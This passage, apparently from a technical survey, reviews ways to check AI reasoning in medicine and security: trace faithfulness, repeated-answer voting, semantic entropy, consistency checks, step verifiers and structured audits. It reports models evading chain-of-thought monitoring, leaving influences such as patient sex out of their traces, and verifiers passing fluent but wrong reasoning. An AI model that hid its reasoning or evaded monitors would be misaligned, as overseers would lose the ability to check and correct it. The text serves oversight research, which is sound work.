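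The full trace may also reveal less than it used to. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This finding rests mainly on tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring. The technology news site The Stack quotes OpenAI as saying that Astra more often produces empty or nearly empty traces.

### Tasks that need written steps

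Most hint experiments use hints that a model can follow without writing anything down. If a task is too hard to solve that way, the model has to do some of its reasoning in writing, where a reader should be able to see it.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tested this idea on mathematics questions that a model had failed in all ten attempts. Researchers gave the model one of 131 clues to the answer, some of which took several steps to work out, so a correct answer meant that the model had used the clue. In 21,272 runs where the model could not decode the clue without writing out its reasoning, METR found only three in which the trace plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed how the model decoded it. A separate model that read the traces detected 99.3% of clue use, with a false-positive rate of 3.8%.

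METR's standard was looser than the one in the hint studies. A trace passed if it showed the working, even if it claimed the numbers came from a dream. The researchers also used an unusual prompt to make models rely on the clues, and they acknowledge that the prompt may have led models to mention the clues more often.

A 2026 replication by Dhoot covered 11 models from six families. Every model followed simple hints without saying so 3 to 38 percentage points more often than expected by chance. For hints that required calculation, the excess was at most about 5 points. Some models may have been unable to decode the harder hints, so the drop may not be entirely due to models disclosing them more often. Which tasks need written steps also depends on the model. Most models needed them to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. Written reasoning may therefore reveal less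 about how models reach their answers as they learn to do more without writing.

A medical experiment shows a more immediate limit. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, gave models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families a difficult diagnosis task. They compared the probability of the correct diagnosis with a patient attribute in the prompt (p₁) and without it (p₀). The share of correct answers that depended on the attribute is then at least:

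R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

For example, if a model were right 50% of the time with the attribute and 40% without it, the attribute would have influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers. Bürger and colleagues then looked only at cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the diagnosis without written steps. In these cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers and another clinical attribute influenced at least 24%, but these influences almost never appeared in the traces.

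This is consistent with METR's result if the task is considered separately from the influence on the answer. A model may have to write out the conversion of laboratory values into familiar units, so the conversion appears in the trace, but it may take the patient's sex into account without writing anything. Sex can be a legitimate factor in a diagnosis, so the finding is not evidence of bias. But a clinician who checked the traces for bias would find almost no mention of sex. The method also gives only a rate over many runs and cannot identify which traces omit the influence.

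### Checking the argument or its cause

For many reports, it hardly matters what produced the answer. A clinician can confirm the 300 mg dose by hand, and a vulnerability report that includes an input that crashes the program is convincing however the model found the vulnerability. Mathematicians judge proofs the same way. If the steps are enough to establish the conclusion and someone checks each one against the source, readers can rely on the report without knowing what went on inside the model.

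A report can reach the wrong verdict even when every written step is true, because it can leave evidence out. Suppose a model reviews a function that is safe only if every part of the program that calls it first checks the length of the input. The report names three callers, correctly states that each makes the check, and declares the function safe, but a fourth caller does not make the check. The verdict rests on the unwritten claim that there are no other callers. The model might have stopped searching because a comment in the code said that the security team had approved the module, and the report would not show this.

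*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes how written reasoning can hide what produced the answer. A model makes many small choices as it writes, such as which fact to raise next, and hidden information can influence those choices while each passage remains plausible, so a search for logical errors finds little. The essay argues that such nudges are unlikely to support complicated schemes. That is reassuring about sabotage, but less so about a simple mistake such as a missed caller.

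One remedy is to require the report to state that its list of callers is complete, so that a search of the code can refute the claim. This works less well for a diagnosis, because there is no definitive list of findings that deserve mention. A clinician can instead read the chart before seeing the model's argument, which takes time but does not depend on which findings the model selected.

The people responsible for the system can also test for the influence directly by removing the comment about the security team, or changing the patient's sex where it should make no difference, and comparing the conclusions. The comparison needs several runs of each version, because a model's answers vary from run to run and a single changed conclusion proves little.

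## Comparing repeated answers and answers to related questions

A model's answers can vary between runs because the model normally picks each word partly at random. A reviewer can use this variation as a check by running the model several times and seeing whether the answers agree. This requires neither the reasoning trace nor an answer key.

Comparing repeated answers began as a way to raise accuracy. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had models write 40 traces for each problem and kept the most common final answer. With PaLM-540B, accuracy on school-level word problems rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. The researchers reasoned that several lines of reasoning often lead to the right answer, while faulty traces are less likely to agree on the same wrong one. Despite its name, self-consistency compares only final answers and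 does not test whether any trace is internally consistent.

### What a vote can correct

Suppose that a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right 70% of the time. If the errors in five runs are independent, the majority is right whenever at least three runs are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

If a model is right 70% of the time and its errors are independent across runs, the majority answer from five runs is right 83.7% of the time. But if the model always fails on the same 30% of questions, all five runs agree and the vote's accuracy stays at 70%.

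The table adds an invented case between these two. In this case, the model always fails on 15% of the questions. On the rest, its errors are independent and each run is right 82.4% of the time, so a single run is still right 70% of the time overall.

| Errors | Majority is right | Votes that are unanimous | Unanimous votes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 83.7% | 17% | 99% |
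| Half fixed, half independent | 81.5% | 47% | 68% |
| All fixed | 70.0% | 100% | 70% |

In the middle case, voting improves accuracy almost as much as it does with independent errors, but unanimous votes are wrong more often than split ones. Split votes are right 93% of the time, so a reviewer who checked only those would miss the riskier group. Something similar happens with real models. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) cites work by Tan and colleagues in which detectors based on agreement did worse than chance on errors that a model repeats.

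### Grouping answers by meaning

Answers in free text rarely match word for word. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore group them by meaning first. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a language model judges. The spread of the groups is the semantic entropy:

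SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

P(c) is the probability that an answer falls into group c, and the sum runs over all groups. If the provider does not disclose word probabilities, P(c) is the share of sampled answers in the group. Suppose seven of ten answers to the dosing question mean 300 mg three times a day, two mean 400 mg and one means 200 mg. An answer of "900 mg a day in three equal doses" would count in the 300 mg group. The entropy of the ten answers is 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten meant the same and 2.30 if all ten had different meanings.

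Farquhar and colleagues used the AUROC to measure how well semantic entropy predicts errors. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 over 30 combinations of question sets and models, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping answers by meaning. The models tested are now old. For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and compared several answers to those questions.

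The grouping can go wrong. In one example, it separated answers that gave a full date from answers that gave only the year. Vulnerability reports are also hard to group, since "missing length check" and "buffer overflow" may describe one flaw or two. Comparing repeated translations of a rule into logic avoids some of this ambiguity, because a solver can test whether two formulas are equivalent. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for example because its training data contained a common misconception.

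### Questions whose answers must fit together

Asking a related question can sometimes expose an error that repeating the original question does not. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses pairs of relations P and Q such that if the inputs x₁, x₂, … satisfy P, the correct answers must satisfy Q. When a model's answers violate Q, at least one of them is wrong, although the test does not show which. For example, "Is this function safe?" and "Does this function contain a vulnerability?" must get opposite answers, and under the same per-kilogram dosing rule, a heavier patient cannot need a smaller dose than a lighter one.

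They tested two OpenAI models on forecasts, whose correctness nobody could yet know. The table gives the share of tests with a strong violation.

| Relation | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Reworded questions get the same probability | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Forecasts for successive years move in the only possible direction, as with sports records | 42.0% | 16.0% |
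| Bayes' rule: P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

A violation counted as strong if its score exceeded 0.2. For negation, this means the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2. For Bayes' rule, the score is the square root of the gap between the two sides, so a gap of just over 0.04 is enough. The high rates in the last row therefore partly reflect a stricter test. Random variation between runs explained less than 20% of the strong violations in the rewording test.

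Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5-turbo for bail decisions on 1,560 suspects, then asked again after making the criminal records better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the forecasting tests to ten rules and put all violations on one scale, the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If a model gives an event probability p and its negation probability q, the violation is:

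V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

With p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, V is about 0.01, the researchers' threshold for failure. With p = 0.89 and q = 0.01, p + q is also 0.1 away from 1, but V is about 0.06 because the same error increases V more when the probabilities are near 0 or 1. The reasoning model o1-mini failed the negation test on 58% of questions from prediction markets.

Models whose forecasts followed the rules more closely were often more accurate, but this depended on the rule. For the rule on conditional probability, the correlation between violations and forecasting error was 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. For negation, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. These correlations compare models with each other, so they do not show that a violation identifies which of a model's forecasts are wrong. Adjusting GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to fit a rule did not reliably make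 them more accurate. A model that answered 50% to every question would pass the negation and rewording tests.

A medical study found that models that agree with themselves more often can also make more mistakes. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) asked ten models to produce something with a given property, such as a deliberately incomplete explanation, and then to judge whether it had that property. The models whose judgements agreed more often with their own earlier output also reproduced more of the clinical mistakes that physicians had validated. This pattern appeared when comparing models, but it did not predict which medical concepts a given model would get wrong. Ten models is a small sample, and a tendency to say yes may have inflated some agreement scores.

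### Rewording medical questions

A rewording test depends on paraphrases that keep the original question's meaning. *PSF-Med* (2026) gives an example in which the image model MedGemma 4B answers yes when asked whether an X-ray shows a pneumothorax, but no when asked about "a collapsed lung". The paper also uses "lung collapse" as a paraphrase of atelectasis, which is a different condition from pneumothorax. Some of the changed answers may therefore reflect ambiguous wording, and a clinician should confirm that the questions in each pair mean the same thing.

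The test also needs a baseline for how often answers change when the original wording is repeated. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) tested three frontier models on clinical cases in which the decision depends on the patient's values. Rewording the cases changed fewer than 9% of decisions on average, which was statistically indistinguishable from the 3% that changed without rewording. Reversing the patient's preference changed far more decisions, as it should.

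Stable answers are not necessarily more accurate. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), four pathology systems changed between 8% and 23% of their answers after rewording, with no detectable change in accuracy. Changes from right to wrong must have roughly balanced those from wrong to right. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that extra training reduced the share of answers that changed from 14.6% to 4.4% on 158 chest X-ray questions. Accuracy was 84.2% before the training and 82.3% after.

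### Ranking a model's own solutions

When every run gives the same wrong answer, voting and semantic entropy raise no alarm. Chaudhury, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty*, look for instability in how the model ranks its own solutions:

1. The model writes five solutions to a problem.
2. A program randomly picks four pairs that link all five solutions, and the model chooses the better solution in each pair.
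3. A statistical model converts the choices into a strength θ for each solution, where the probability that solution i beats solution j is exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ)). PageRank, an algorithm known from web search, then converts these probabilities into weights that add up to 1.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has five sets of weights.

If H is the entropy of a set of weights, calculated as above, the instability of the ranking is:

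across-trial instability = H(average weights) − average of H(weights in each trial)

The last term is the within-trial ambiguity. Instability is high when each trial strongly favours one solution but the favoured solution changes between trials. When every trial weights all five solutions equally, instability is 0 and ambiguity reaches its maximum of 1.61. On mathematical problems, high instability tended to accompany wrong answers, while high ambiguity tended to accompany right ones, perhaps because several solutions were good.

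Adding the ranking to the entropy of the answers helped some models much more than others. On 993 synthetic arithmetic problems, a score for how well the signal identifies reliable questions rose from 0.382 to 0.512 for Amazon Nova Premier, but only from 0.650 to 0.655 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On HotpotQA, which tests factual retrieval, Claude's score fell from 0.839 to 0.742 because the solutions differed mainly in style, which left little basis for ranking them.

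These tests count a question as unreliable if any of the five solutions is wrong. When the answers differ, at least one must be wrong, so disagreement never causes a false alarm. The method is meant for the harder case, where all five solutions give the same wrong answer, but the scores don't separate the two cases, so they don't show how often the ranking catches the harder one. The procedure also takes 25 model calls per question, five to write the solutions and 20 to compare them.

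### How well disagreement predicts error

On hard questions, agreement between runs is a weak guide to whether an answer is correct. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers from the GPT-4.1 family to graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. Agreement correlated with the majority answer being correct in every comparison, but the correlation coefficients were only 0.20 to 0.59. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a science question matched, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time, compared with 36% for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. An exploratory check suggested that Claude and GPT models share some of their confident errors, so agreement between models from different providers is not fully independent evidence.

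In medicine, how well agreement between repeated answers predicts correctness depends heavily on the difficulty of the questions. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-32B on specialist questions, and the model answered only about 15% correctly. Agreement among five runs predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.522, close to chance, because the model kept giving the same wrong answers. For cancer treatment recommendations, *CancerGUIDE* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.582 for DeepSeek-R1's agreement with itself. Self-agreement was a better predictor for other models, and agreement between different models was the strongest signal.

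On examinations that models mostly pass, a changed answer is a better warning of error. In *GPT-4o and OpenAI o1 Performance*, the two models took a Spanish medical examination twice and changed ten of 352 answers. Nine of the ten original answers were wrong. Unchanged answers still need checking. *Performance of the Large Language Models* reports that GPT-4o gave the same answer twice to 166 questions from a Chinese nursing examination, and 24 of those answers were wrong.

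Matching answers may also be based on different reasons. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), two models gave the same answer to 94% of clinical questions but shared only 9.3% of the concepts they cited in support.

Security verdicts can vary considerably between runs on the same code. In *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), Claude models judged the code from each of 26 prompts ten times. On average, 81% of runs gave the most common verdict, and fewer than a third of the prompts got the same verdict every time. In *Adaptive Hierarchical Evaluation of LLMs and SAST tools for CWE Prediction* (2026), three runs agreed on the type of weakness for between 8% and 82% of code samples, depending on the model and the dataset.

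In a search for vulnerabilities, a majority vote can discard real ones that only a few runs find. Pooling the findings from all runs keeps them, but also keeps more false alarms. In *The History Is the Detector* (2026), three runs produced on average 76% of the findings produced by ten. More runs did not help where the system lacked the knowledge to detect a flaw.

Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026), in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, ran five identical scans of ten small JavaScript projects with each of five Claude configurations. They compared the findings with those of a conventional scanner sold by their employer, Snyk. Of the 156 findings that recurred in all five scans, 134 (86%) matched the scanner's. Of the 163 that did not always recur, 24 (15%) matched. The true difference is probably smaller, because a match required only the same type of vulnerability, while an unmatched finding counted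 as recurring only if the file and line were also the same.

Two findings appeared in all 25 model runs on their projects, and the scanner reported neither. Both were alleged SQL injections, in which an attacker's input changes a database command. Tal and colleagues consider one probably real and a gap in their own product. The other was false because the function that supposedly ran the command only printed it and returned an empty list.

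## Scoring each reasoning step with a verifier model

Checking each reasoning step might have shown that the SQL injection all 25 model runs reported did not exist. A verifier that has and understands the code can reject the claim that the function runs a database command.

Most step verifiers come from work on mathematics, where developers began by scoring whole solutions. An outcome reward model gives each solution one score and learns from whether the final answers were right. These labels are easy to produce where an answer key exists, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that they do not show which step caused a failure. A process reward model scores every step. For the dosing trace with the arithmetic slip, an outcome model can at best give the 320 mg answer a low score, while a process model can give a low score to the faulty step, 60 × 15 = 960.

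*StepWiser* (2025) credits Lightman and colleagues with first showing, in 2023, that a process model can be significantly better than an outcome model at picking the best of many solutions. Their training data required 800,000 human labels for only 12,000 problems, according to *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025). Many newer verifiers write out their own reasoning before judging a step. For example, *GPRM* (2026) describes a model that works through the whole trace and ends each assessment with the verdict "correct" or "incorrect".

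### Combining the step scores

For a question q and steps s₁, s₂, …, a process reward model gives step t the score

rₜ = PRM(q, s₁, …, sₜ)

A step's score depends on that step and the ones before it, but not on later ones. A program must combine the scores to accept or reject a whole trace, and the choice of rule can affect the decision. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being correct and errors are independent, all ten are correct only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ = 0.599). The table applies four rules to invented scores. The geometric mean adjusts for the number of steps by taking the nth root of the product of n scores.

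| Scores in the trace | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Twenty steps at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| Nine steps at 0.99, one at 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The fatal step in the last row barely lowers the average score. The minimum score makes the failure clear and identifies the step a reviewer should check. However, the minimum produces more false alarms on long traces. If a verifier wrongly rejects 1% of sound steps, independently, then scoring by the minimum will reject about 18% of sound traces with twenty steps.

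The right rule for combining scores also depends on what the scores mean. Multiplying them gives the probability that the whole trace is correct only if each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar et al., 2026) uses the minimum score for a Qwen model trained to locate the first error, and the last score for the Skywork models, which estimate the chance of eventual success after each step. Multiplying the Skywork estimates would count the same uncertainty several times.

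Another drawback of the product is that leaving out a step can raise the score. Zheng (2026), in *StrictPRMBench*, tested this by taking sets of 32 solutions to the same problem and putting into each set a copy of one solution with a necessary step deleted. This changed the program's choice of best solution 9.6 percentage points more often under the product than under the geometric mean, averaged over seven scoring models and two sets of problems. In the 96% of cases that allowed the cleanest comparison, every change was to the copy with the missing step. For Qwen's scoring model, the difference was only one to two points and could be due to chance.

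Checking only final answers would miss most of this. With Qwen's scores, the two rules chose different solutions to 216 of 500 competition problems, but the chosen answers were correct 74.4% of the time with one rule and 73.8% with the other.

### Where the step labels come from

Human annotators can judge a step directly, but they often disagree. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProcessBench*, a test of 3,400 solutions to mathematical problems. The annotators had doctoral-level expertise and could see reference solutions. The researchers kept a solution only if three of at most five annotators gave the same verdict, and they discarded about 30%. The first three annotators had all agreed on only 48% of the flawed solutions kept from Omni-MATH, the hardest set. The discarded solutions may have been especially difficult, so the test may be easier than real use.

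The annotators marked only the first error, because later steps that build on it, such as 960 ÷ 3 in the dosing example, are hard to classify.

Another method, sampled continuations, replaces annotators with an answer key. A developer cuts the trace after a step, has a model finish it several times and counts how often it reaches the known answer. If six of eight continuations do, the step gets a label of 0.75. The label measures whether the model can still succeed from that point, not whether the step is correct. A model that recalculates 60 × 15 without mentioning the error will still reach 300 mg, so the faulty step gets a high label. Jia and Mu's experiment with edited steps suggests that this is a risk. A correct step can also get a low label if the rest of the problem is too hard for the model. Zheng and colleagues add that the labels depend on the model that writes the continuations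 and may not suit steps from other models.

A stronger model can also label the steps by judging each one directly, but a verifier trained on those labels can inherit the model's mistakes. *SCAN* (2025) describes this method as distilling a large model's ability to detect errors into a smaller one. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared all three sources of labels on ProcessBench. Human labels gave the best results with the least data (264,000 examples), followed by 860,000 examples labelled by a judge model. Labels from sampled continuations gave the worst results, despite being the largest dataset.

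Repeated checks make a judge model's labels more reliable. Rahman and colleagues had a judge model check each solution 16 times and took the majority verdict on every step. These verdicts agreed with the researchers' annotations on 89% of 788 steps, compared with 76% for a single check.

They also tried showing the judge the correct final answer. The verifier trained on the resulting labels scored 66.4 on ProcessBench, slightly below the 67.5 of the one trained on majority verdicts. Their explanation is that a judge shown the answer tends to pass flawed steps that lead to it and reject sound steps that do not.

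### Results on ProcessBench and a harder successor

ProcessBench asks a verifier to name the first faulty step or declare the solution correct. Its F1 score differs from the usual one. If A is the accuracy on flawed solutions and B the accuracy on correct ones, then

F1 = 2AB / (A + B)

*GPRM* reports, for instance, that on Omni-MATH, Llama-3.3-70B located the first error in 28.2% of flawed solutions and passed 90.5% of correct ones. Its F1, the harmonic mean of these two rates, was 43.0, whereas a verifier that passed everything would score zero.

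When the test appeared in 2024, general models prompted as judges did better than most trained step scorers. The reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9 and GPT-4o scored 61.9, while the best scorer not trained by Zheng and colleagues reached 42.1. Later scorers closed much of the gap, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3.

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) then built *Hard2Verify* from recent olympiad problems and solutions to them from three leading models of the time. Experts spent over 500 hours grading 1,860 steps, rejecting any that lacked sufficient justification or built on an earlier error. The table gives F1 scores for locating the first error.

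| Verifier | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 61.2 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 58.0 | 2.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 8.4 |

The weaker judge models failed mainly because they marked nearly every step as correct. GPT-5 was the best verifier in the study, scoring 69.7, and newer models probably do better. Its score rose to 75.7 when the prompt asked for a verdict on every step instead of just the first error. Longer reasoning also raised gpt-oss-120b's F1 when it judged every step, from 61.5 at the lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at the highest. Majority votes over many short attempts by the smaller gpt-oss-20b hardly helped.

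Careful labels still seem to matter. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM had the best overall result in its comparison on ProcessBench. The paper attributes this to additional large-scale step labels. A scorer trained on automatically guessed labels did very badly. These results all concern mathematics, so a high score is weak evidence that a verifier can check a diagnosis or a claim about code.

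### Stopping a model in mid-reasoning

A verifier can also check steps while the model is still writing. The Reasoning Safety Monitor, which Wang, Zhou and colleagues introduced in March 2026, treats each blank line as the end of a step. It sends the problem and all steps so far to a judge model, which checks the newest step for errors. The judge returns a verdict, an error type, a confidence score, a quotation of the faulty passage and an explanation. If the judge reports an error with a high enough confidence score, the monitor stops the model. The judge's prompt tells it to ignore guesses and questions, since exploring ideas is a normal part of reasoning.

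The prompt lists nine types of error. The last column gives their approximate share of the errors in ordinary solutions to olympiad-level problems.

| Stage | Error types | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the problem | Misinterpretation, missing constraints, wrong translation of words into symbols | 35% |
| Reasoning | Logical fallacy, calculation error, inconsistency between steps | 63% |
| Managing the process | Endless loop, drift from the goal, premature conclusion | Under 2% |

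In a test on 450 reasoning traces, the best judge model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, located the first faulty step in 84.88% of them. When it found the right step, it also named the right type of error 85.37% of the time. A trained step scorer, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, located the first faulty step in 68.83% of traces. The traces came from one set of ordinary solutions and four sets in which an attacker had manipulated the model. It is unclear how many came from each set, because the 50 described for each of the five would total only 250.

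In a revised version of the study, the results by error type are less reassuring for medicine and security. The best monitor found 94% of endless loops but only 42% of missing constraints, such as an overlooked kidney disease. Removing the list of error types from the prompt lowered this monitor's overall accuracy by 24 percentage points and its accuracy on loops to 2%. Part of the list's benefit therefore comes from helping the monitor catch errors, such as loops, that rarely occur unless someone attacks the model.

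The same monitor wrongly flagged 1.04% of 193 correct solutions from ProcessBench. ProcessBench contains exactly 193 correct school-level solutions, so the rate may apply only to easy problems.

By stopping the model, the monitor cut the success rate of one attack on DeepSeek-V3.2 from 78% to zero, but someone still has to obtain a correct analysis after a stop. Splitting the reasoning into steps at blank lines can also fail. One model got stuck in a loop without writing any blank lines, so the monitor received the whole loop as a single step. The monitor detected the loop but ran out of space for its reply, and the total time rose from 42 to 50 seconds.

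### Returning a correction

SAFE, a system by Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026), helps the model repair a faulty step and continue. It answers questions that require facts from several passages, such as which of two films has the older director. The model works in small steps, each of which links two things by one relation, for example a film and its director. The process has four stages:

1. The model proposes a step.
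2. A separate verifier checks whether the supplied passages support both things and the relation between them.
3. If they do not, the verifier returns the type of error, a diagnosis and guidance for a correction.
4. The model revises the step, with up to three retries, and continues.

Across five models and three sets of questions, SAFE raised average accuracy from 76.7% to 85.6%. Asking each model to check its own steps lowered the average to 75.2%, although it helped Llama 3.1 8B. SAFE helped newer models less. GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy rose from 86.7% to 90.0% on 300 questions, or ten more correct answers.

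Most of the improvement seems to come from the guidance. Llama 3.1 8B reached 77.9% accuracy with only a diagnosis and 85.4% with only guidance. Answer accuracy alone cannot show whether the verifier mainly caught bad steps or partly solved the questions itself. Models sometimes ignored correct guidance.

Another concern is that the same model, gpt-oss-120b, helped create the verifier's training data, filter out questions that could not be answered from the passages, and grade the final answers. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that a test becomes circular when the same family of judges supplies both the training reward and the final evaluation. Kwon and colleagues addressed part of this problem by regrading the answers with Llama-3.3-70B, and SAFE still came out ahead.

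In the main tests, the passages always contained the necessary evidence. In a smaller experiment, the researchers removed one essential passage and trained the verifier to write a search query when evidence was missing. Accuracy was 44.9% without the search and 85.8% with it. Searching would be valuable in medicine, where a record may lack a test result, but only if the result was recorded elsewhere.

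### Fluent errors and shared mistakes

Verifiers can give high scores to reasoning that reads well but is wrong or irrelevant. Tiwari and colleagues paired unchanged solutions with unrelated questions. Skywork's scorer usually lowered its scores sharply, but Qwen's scores mostly stayed high. A verifier with this weakness could approve a sound calculation attached to the wrong patient. When the researchers inserted false assumptions into the reasoning, Qwen's scorer penalised some heavily and missed many others, while Skywork's penalties were weaker overall. Rewording barely changed either scorer's scores, so a test that varied only the style would have made both look robust.

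Checking a step also requires knowledge of the subject. Pandit and colleagues found that the models best at catching errors were roughly those best at solving hard problems. In one example, a model proved a claim for a single input and then stated it as a general result. The judge model Seed-OSS-36B accepted this step, which the human experts rejected. Medical step verifiers, covered in a later section, are meant to supply such subject knowledge.

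Even a knowledgeable verifier may share the mistakes of the model it checks. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied this with 37 models and nine kinds of task. Their verifiers judged whole answers instead of single steps. The researchers measured the benefit as

verifier gain = precision for passed answers − accuracy without a verifier

Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and its verifier passes 95% of the right answers. If the verifier passes 40% of the wrong answers, accuracy among the answers it passes is 14.7 percentage points higher than the model's own. If it passes 80% of them, the gain falls to 3.5 points. In the study, the gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from a different model family. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to pass their own wrong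 answers.

Shared mistakes are only one possible reason a model checks its own solutions poorly. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions, so another check by the same model may find few more errors. *Verification Mirage* (2026) points out that a lenient verifier accepts many wrong answers, whichever model wrote them. In the olympiad test, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were both worst at finding errors in Gemini's solutions, which suggests that those errors were harder to spot.

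A verifier built from the same model can still help if it works differently. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists possible advantages, including a narrower task, a fresh look at the source and instructions drawn from past failures. SAFE provides some evidence for this. Its verifier, a specially trained version of Qwen3-8B, raised the accuracy of the ordinary Qwen3-8B from 80.6% to 86.3%. When the ordinary model checked its own steps, accuracy fell to 77.5%.

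## Making the model reason in a fixed structure

A step verifier judges the steps that a model has written, so it can easily pass a trace that leaves one out. A structured record makes omissions easier to spot. Its designer decides in advance which fields an analysis needs, and the model has to fill them in. For the dosing example, a record might look like this:

| Field | Content | Location of the evidence |
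|---|---|---|
| Weight | 60 kg | Chart, line 4 |
| Kidney function | (empty) | (empty) |
| Rule | 15 mg per kg per day, in three doses | Guideline, section 2 |
| Daily dose | 900 mg | Calculated from weight and rule |
| Conclusion | 300 mg three times a day | Calculated from daily dose |

A short program can detect the empty field, compare the weight with line 4 of the chart and redo the arithmetic. But it can only detect omissions the designer foresaw. Without a field for kidney function, the same record would look complete.

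Programs can also check how steps depend on each other. In *Prove What You Can* (2026), which deals with logic problems, each step has an identifier and lists the earlier steps that support it. A program confirms that the identifiers are unique and that no step relies on a later one, which rules out circular arguments.

A fixed structure may improve the model's answers and make its reasoning easier to check, but either benefit can occur without the other. A model following a template can reason more carefully but still write prose that no program can check, while an easily checked record may contain answers that are no better than before.

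### Traces that look like programs

In *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write its reasoning as a series of function calls. Each step has a name from a short list, its inputs and its output. The trace looks like the log of a Python program, but the model writes every output itself instead of running code, so a step can be anything from a sum to a judgement about a clinical note.

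One task is to calculate medical scores that add points for each rule a patient meets. The model first lists the rules. For each one, it finds the patient's value, converts the units, decides whether the rule applies and updates the score. If the trace contains four rules but only three evaluations, a program can detect the omission by counting.

The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to imitate structured traces written by Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7. They then trained it on problems, rewarding correct answers and adherence to the format. For comparison, they trained another copy to reason in ordinary prose.

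Across ten benchmarks, the structured model averaged 59.9% and the prose model 59.1%. The structured model did better on five benchmarks and worse on the other five. Its largest gain was on medical calculations that use a formula (83.6% against 75.9%), which were part of its training. It scored lower on graduate-level science questions (34.3% against 38.4%). The training texts differed in more than format, since much of the prose came from the datasets' own solutions. Leng and colleagues also report that the structured model led by nearly ten points on the training tasks, but the comparison was with models that had not had the same training. They say their main aim is to make analysis easier, not to raise accuracy.

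### Auditing the traces

The researchers wrote simple programs, called audits, to check the traces on two kinds of medical calculation. The table compares the accuracy of the final answers for traces that failed the audits and traces that passed.

| Task | What the audit requires | Traces that failed | Correct answers if failed | Correct answers if passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | One data-extraction step per rule | 13.2% | 22% | 46% |
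| Rules | One evaluation step per rule | 14.0% | 21% | 47% |
| Rules | Correct addition of all rule results | 20.3% | 26% | 48% |
| Formulas | A well-formatted result | 22.0% | 77% | 86% |
| Formulas | Exact arithmetic | 49.0% | 84% | 83% |

On the rule-based task, traces that failed one of these audits were 22 to 26 percentage points less likely to have a correct answer. This doesn't prove that skipping a rule caused the error, because a difficult note could cause both the skipped rule and the wrong answer. The audits also miss most wrong answers. The figures imply that even the addition audit, which flagged the most traces, caught only about a quarter of wrong answers.

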